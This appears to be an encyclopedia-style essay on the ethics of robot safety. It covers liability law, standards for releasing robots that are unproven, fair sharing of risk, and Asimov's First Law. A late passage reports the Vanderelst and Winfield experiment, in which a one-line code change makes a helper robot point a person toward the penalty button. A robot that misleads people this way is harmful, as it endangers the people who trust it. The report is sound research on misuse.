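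### American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Manufacturers are generally strictly liable for an item that departs from its intended design, such as a robot arm with a cracked weld. For a design flaw, courts in many states ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative, which is close to asking whether it was careless. A programming error appears in every copy of the program, so courts will often treat it as a design flaw. The victim may then have to show what a better program would have done.

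American courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, but a robot plainly is one. Injured workers usually can't sue their employer, because they receive workers' compensation instead, but they can sue the robot's manufacturer. The family of the man killed by a robot arm in 1979 sued the arm's manufacturer, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

### What strict liability leaves open

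Strict liability solves the problem of who should pay. It is fair for a company that profits from a robot to pay for the robot's errors, and the victim doesn't have to wait while someone searches through the work of hundreds of programmers. Strict liability also gives the company a financial reason to look for errors, including those nobody could blame it for missing.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that focusing on who has to pay overlooks other parts of responsibility, including the answerability that Nissenbaum emphasised. A company can settle a claim without admitting or explaining anything, and the settlement may forbid the victim to discuss it. The victim has money but no account of what happened, and the owners of identical robots learn nothing about the error. Compensation also doesn't resolve whether the company should have exposed that person to the robot.

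Strict liability also treats an honest mistake and a deliberate gamble alike. Suppose a company discovers an error that will probably injure ten people. Compensation would cost €1 million per person, and correcting the error would cost €20 million. If compensation were its only concern, the company would save €10 million by leaving the error in place. A large fine, a ban on sales or a criminal charge against the managers could change that calculation, but the heaviest penalties usually depend on proof of what the managers knew.

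## When people may be exposed to a robot not shown to be safe

Compensation and punishment come after an injury, but somebody first has to decide whether to put the robot near people, usually without knowing how often it will hurt them. No test a company can finish before release will show that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours. Some people would make the company wait until it has shown the robot is safe. Others would allow release once the robot does less harm than the people it replaces, and a third group would allow a gradual, monitored release.

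### Waiting for proof of safety

The case for waiting depends on who must justify the risk. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by others, and that anyone who overrides this right needs a good enough reason. A robot company creates the danger and earns money from it, so it should supply the reason. A short test would miss most rare errors, so it is not enough that nobody has found a dangerous one yet. Drug companies already have to provide trial evidence before they may sell a new medicine.

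If proof of safety means proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, requiring it before use amounts to a ban, because only use can provide enough hours of operation to measure that rate. A ban might be right for a robot that does little good. But it would also keep out a robot that would have prevented more injuries than it caused, and nobody would learn which kind it was. Requiring proof before use is more reasonable when safety depends on something engineers can show in advance, such as a fence, a motor too weak to crush a hand, or a short safety program. The requirement then gives companies a reason to design robots that way.

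### Doing less harm than people

The argument for releasing a robot as soon as it is safer than people is that further delay allows preventable injuries. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, apply this argument to driverless cars. They think it is unethical to sell such cars while human drivers are safer. They also think driving by hand should be illegal once the cars are safer for third parties, because a human driver would then be imposing an avoidable risk on others, as a drunk driver does now.

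The amount of evidence needed to show that a robot is no more dangerous than a person depends on how often people cause harm. Suppose human drivers injure someone once every million miles. A driverless fleet then needs 3 million miles without an injury to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish in 300 days, but they would have to drive on roads with people. A person unloading a dishwasher hardly ever injures anyone else. If that happens once every 10 million hours, a humanoid needs 30 million hours without an injury to show the same thing. Safety is therefore hardest to demonstrate this way for work that people already do safely, which includes most housework.

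The result also depends on what the robot is compared with. Lundgren (2024), in *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles*, criticises a study that compared Waymo's driverless cars with old human-driven ones. The choice is between future driverless cars and future human-driven cars, which could carry safety technology that exists today but is still rare. By the same reasoning, a factory should compare a lifting robot with a worker who has a hoist, not with one who lifts by hand.

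### Releasing a robot step by step

Lin and colleagues, who called gradual release a moral minimum, would first test a robot in places without people, then require it to pass harder and harder tests, and let it meet civilians only at the end. They also suggest using armed robots at first only in areas of heavy fighting, which civilians have presumably left. A humanoid maker could similarly start in a fenced warehouse. Lin and colleagues' position overlaps with the previous one, because they would accept full deployment once tests indicated that the robot's mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

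Of the three approaches, only gradual release produces the missing evidence while limiting how many people are at risk when least is known. By the 3/r rule, a company that has seen no dangerous failures must still allow for up to three in the next stage if that stage doubles the total hours. If each stage adds only a tenth, the company must allow for up to 0.3 failures in the next one. It will then need 25 stages to increase the total tenfold, which gives it more chances to stop.

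People supervising the robot are a weak safeguard. Sparrow and Howard expect that an ordinary person supervising a car that is 99.9 percent reliable will soon stop paying attention. They cite research suggesting that a distracted person needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand the situation again. Companies may also hurry through the stages. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) warned that a "rush to market" makes bad programming more likely, and cited the US Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. A company should therefore decide before each stage what result would make it withdraw the robot.

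### Hansson's objection to adding up

Conventional risk analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity, adds up the results for everyone, and accepts the risk if the total benefit is greater. Hansson objects that this ignores who benefits and who is harmed. Under this method, a large enough gain for a robot's customers would justify almost any danger to a cleaner who gains nothing.

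Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the only qualified repairman goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman therefore leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. Many people would disagree when ten deaths are likely, but most would at least want to know whether he had volunteered, which the calculation doesn't include.

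Hansson accepts that adding up works fairly well for traffic rules, because luck evens out over many separate accidents. Robots fit this condition less well, because thousands of them may fail on the same day if they receive the same faulty update.

An absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid driving, so Hansson looks for a less strict rule. Requiring that each person gain more than they risk from every activity would still be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers may endanger each other if each benefits from a system in which everyone may drive. A factory may endanger neighbors who never use its products, if they use products from a factory that endangers someone else. But a society could meet this condition and still give all the dangerous work to a lower class that gained almost nothing from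 it. Hansson's final rule therefore requires that the system benefit each person it puts at risk and give each a fair share of the advantages.

Medicine follows a stricter rule than engineering. Hansson explains in *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) that in clinical trials, the benefits to each participant must outweigh the risks to that participant. He thinks the fields differ because of tradition and social relations, not deliberate argument. A company that tries out a humanoid in people's homes is, like a clinical trial, collecting data by exposing people to an unproven product, so the medical rule seems the better model.

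### Four people near a robot

Lin and colleagues write that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on whether people give informed consent, who is affected, how serious and probable the harm is, and who decides. These factors can differ among people near the same robot, so a risk that is acceptable for one person may not be for another.

| Person | Consent | Vulnerability | Benefit | Who decides |
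|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | Partial, if refusing could cost the job | Trained adult | Less heavy work, but perhaps fewer jobs | Employer |
| Buyer at home | Yes, if well informed | Usually an untrained adult | Housework done | Buyer |
| Buyer's child | None | Small, curious and untrained | Mostly indirect | Parents |
| Passer-by | None | Could be anyone | Often none | Company and city |

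The worker's consent is worth little if refusing means dismissal. Lin and colleagues raise the same doubt about soldiers, who generally can't refuse an order. The employer could make the arrangement fairer by giving workers the power to stop the robot and by sharing the gains with them, for example through shorter hours.

The buyer can consent properly only if the manufacturer also explains what it doesn't know. For example, 100,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the robot fails dangerously less than once every 33,000 hours or so, which is about 11 years if it works eight hours a day.

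Parents may accept some risks for a child, as they do when they buy a bicycle the child will enjoy. But a robot mainly saves the parents time, and the force limits for robots come from tests on adults. Until there is better evidence, the parents could let the robot work only in a room the child can't enter.

The passer-by has the strongest complaint. Lin (2016) suggests in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that a driverless car's occupants should arguably bear most or all of the risk, because they brought the machine into a public space. A delivery company could similarly program its robot to hit a wall and break its cargo rather than hit a person. To represent passers-by, a city could require a licence that it can withdraw.

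Consent can't settle all of these cases. If every passer-by had to agree, any one of them could veto any robot, just as one person could veto all driving under the same rule. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to, but Hansson points out that reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk. Compensation also falls short, because it goes only to people the robot injures. Someone who lives with the danger for years and is never hit receives nothing, though that person must get a fair share too.

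Lin and colleagues consider three standards for deciding whether people may be exposed to a robot's risks: each individual's own judgement, what a fair and informed member of the community would accept, and objective evidence. They choose evidence, but recognise that there may be none until somebody has faced the risk. They propose long testing without people, but this can't show what a robot does when a child hangs from its arm. Somebody must still decide on incomplete evidence whether to release the robot, and a company that profits from the release should not make that decision alone.

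They also conclude that using military robots does not require informed consent, since the laws of war don't entitle civilians to know the risks they face. That reason does not apply to a robot used in a kitchen.

### A robot that halves injuries

Suppose a warehouse company employs 10,000 packers, of whom 200 hurt their backs each year. It also employs 2,000 drivers and cleaners, who are almost never injured. The company brings in strong robots to do much of the lifting. Back injuries fall to 80, but the robots crush the hands or feet of 20 drivers and cleaners. Total injuries fall from 200 to 100.

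Whether this is an improvement depends first on how serious the injuries are. The robots prevent 120 back injuries and cause 20 crush injuries, so if a crush injury is more than six times as bad as a back injury, they do more harm than good.

Even if the injuries are equally bad, the packers' risk has fallen from 2 percent a year to 0.8 percent, while the drivers' and cleaners' risk has risen from almost nothing to 1 percent. Suppose barriers would cut crush injuries to two but slow the robots, raising back injuries to 110. The total would be 112 injuries instead of 100, so conventional risk analysis would reject the barriers. Hansson's rule would favour them, because without them the drivers and cleaners carry a new risk for other people's benefit. The packers would still be much safer than before if the barriers were installed.

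Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, discusses a similar case, in which driverless cars halve US road deaths, then about 32,000 a year. They might do this by saving 20,000 people but killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Lin doubts that a net saving is always enough, since few people would welcome cars that saved all 32,000 but killed 31,000 others. A rule requiring the cars to save at least twice as many people as they kill would be arbitrary.

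Lin also offers a defence of the cars. Chance largely determines who dies on the road, and nobody has a right to be spared bad luck, so replacing some victims with others need not violate anyone's rights. This defence is convincing if the cars lower everyone's risk, for example from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. It doesn't work for the warehouse company, because the drivers and cleaners could have known in advance that their own risk would rise.

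### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

One reason to demand more of machines than of people is that programmers have time to think. Lin (2016) compares them with a startled driver who swerves into oncoming traffic. People usually forgive the driver, who had only an instant to react, but a programmer makes the decision long before the accident. Another reason is that drunk and exhausted drivers worsen the average human safety record, so a driverless car slightly safer than average could still be more dangerous than a sober, careful driver.

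On the other side, an injury is just as bad whether a person or a robot causes it. Lin and colleagues ask why a robot should have to tell soldiers from civilians more accurately than people can. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for accidents may delay driverless systems that would greatly reduce the risks. In the warehouse, each year of delay means 100 more injuries. If the company waited three years to reduce the robots' annual total from 100 to 50, there would be 300 extra injuries, and the better robots would need six years to make up for them. If it could have improved the robots just as quickly after release, the delay would have prevented no injuries.

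People may demand a higher standard partly because they can identify the 20 workers who were crushed but not the packers whom the robots spared. Hansson observes that societies spend far more on rescuing known individuals than on preventing the same number of anonymous deaths, and finds this hard to justify. A stricter standard seems fair for errors that programmers had time to prevent and for risks to people who gain nothing, but it is a poor reason to hold back a robot that clearly makes everyone safer.

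### Asimov's First Law

Some researchers would build moral rules into the robot itself. The best-known rules of this kind come from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Winfield, Michael and colleagues write in *Machine Ethics* that nobody has seriously proposed Asimov's laws for real robots, although the idea that robots should actively prevent harm has serious supporters.

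A robot can follow the First Law only if the rest of its software works. The robot has to perceive the person and the danger, predict the result of each possible action, and carry out the action it selects. The Uber car in Tempe never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a rule against hitting pedestrians would not have saved her. If a robot's arm controller has a reversed sign, the robot may correctly decide to pull its arm away from a child but push the arm towards the child instead. Suppose perception and prediction each work in 99 percent of dangerous situations and control in 99.9 percent, and their errors are independent. The robot would fail to follow the law in about one in 48 dangerous situations, even if the programmers had written the law perfectly.

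Perceiving danger also takes more than detecting a person. Winfield and colleagues note that a frail old person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence changes the situation again.

In some situations, a robot cannot obey Asimov's First Law even when its software works. In *Crashing Into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) asks what a car that followed Asimov's rules would do in an accident where somebody must be harmed. The First Law forbids every option, including doing nothing.

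### A helper that turns against people

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that a robot that protects people differs little from one that works against them. They placed two Nao humanoids, each 60 centimetres tall, in a small arena with two marked spots on the floor as buttons. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. One robot played a person who didn't know which was which, and the other played a helper that did.

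About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the "person" would go wherever it pointed. It then gave each robot's predicted position a score,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away.

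The original helper selected the action with the best score for the "person". When the "person" headed for the wrong button, the helper waved and pointed to the right one, and otherwise it did not interfere. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code so that the helper used its own score, and it walked to the rewarded button itself, whatever the "person" was doing. In the last version, they put a minus sign in front of the "person's" score. The helper now pointed to the wrong button whenever the "person" was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the "person" was already making a mistake.

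They concluded that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones, because both need to predict what people will do. They considered having each robot check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but thought this would not stop a determined designer or hacker. In their view, preventing misuse requires laws and regulation, and responsibility always remains with people.

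They were concerned about deliberate misuse, but a programmer can also type a minus sign by accident. A simple test would reveal a sign that was always wrong, but might miss one that was wrong only in rare conditions. The experiment was small, and its "person" was programmed to trust the helper. Limits on speed and force would not stop a robot from harming people by giving them bad advice.

Winfield still supports ethical robots. Winfield and colleagues describe a child about to walk into a hole in the pavement while looking at her phone. A passer-by who stops her has done something good as well as safe, and they think a robot built to do the same would express its designers' good intentions. Robots such as driverless cars will make choices that affect people's welfare in any case, so designers should consider those choices in advance. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental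 demonstrations of ethical robots, all very limited. They want guarantees for the decision process and protection against misuse before anyone uses such robots in the real world.

Mathematical methods can provide part of that guarantee. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a model of a similar decision program and used model checking, which examines every state the model can reach. They verified that the program chooses actions that keep people from harm whenever possible. A check like this should catch a misplaced minus sign in the model, but people still have to decide the program's priorities, and engineers must ensure that the robot runs the same program and that its sensors detect the person. A robot with moral rules could refuse to hand a knife to a child, a danger that a speed limit can't prevent, but it would still need the speed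 limit in case the software behind those rules failed.
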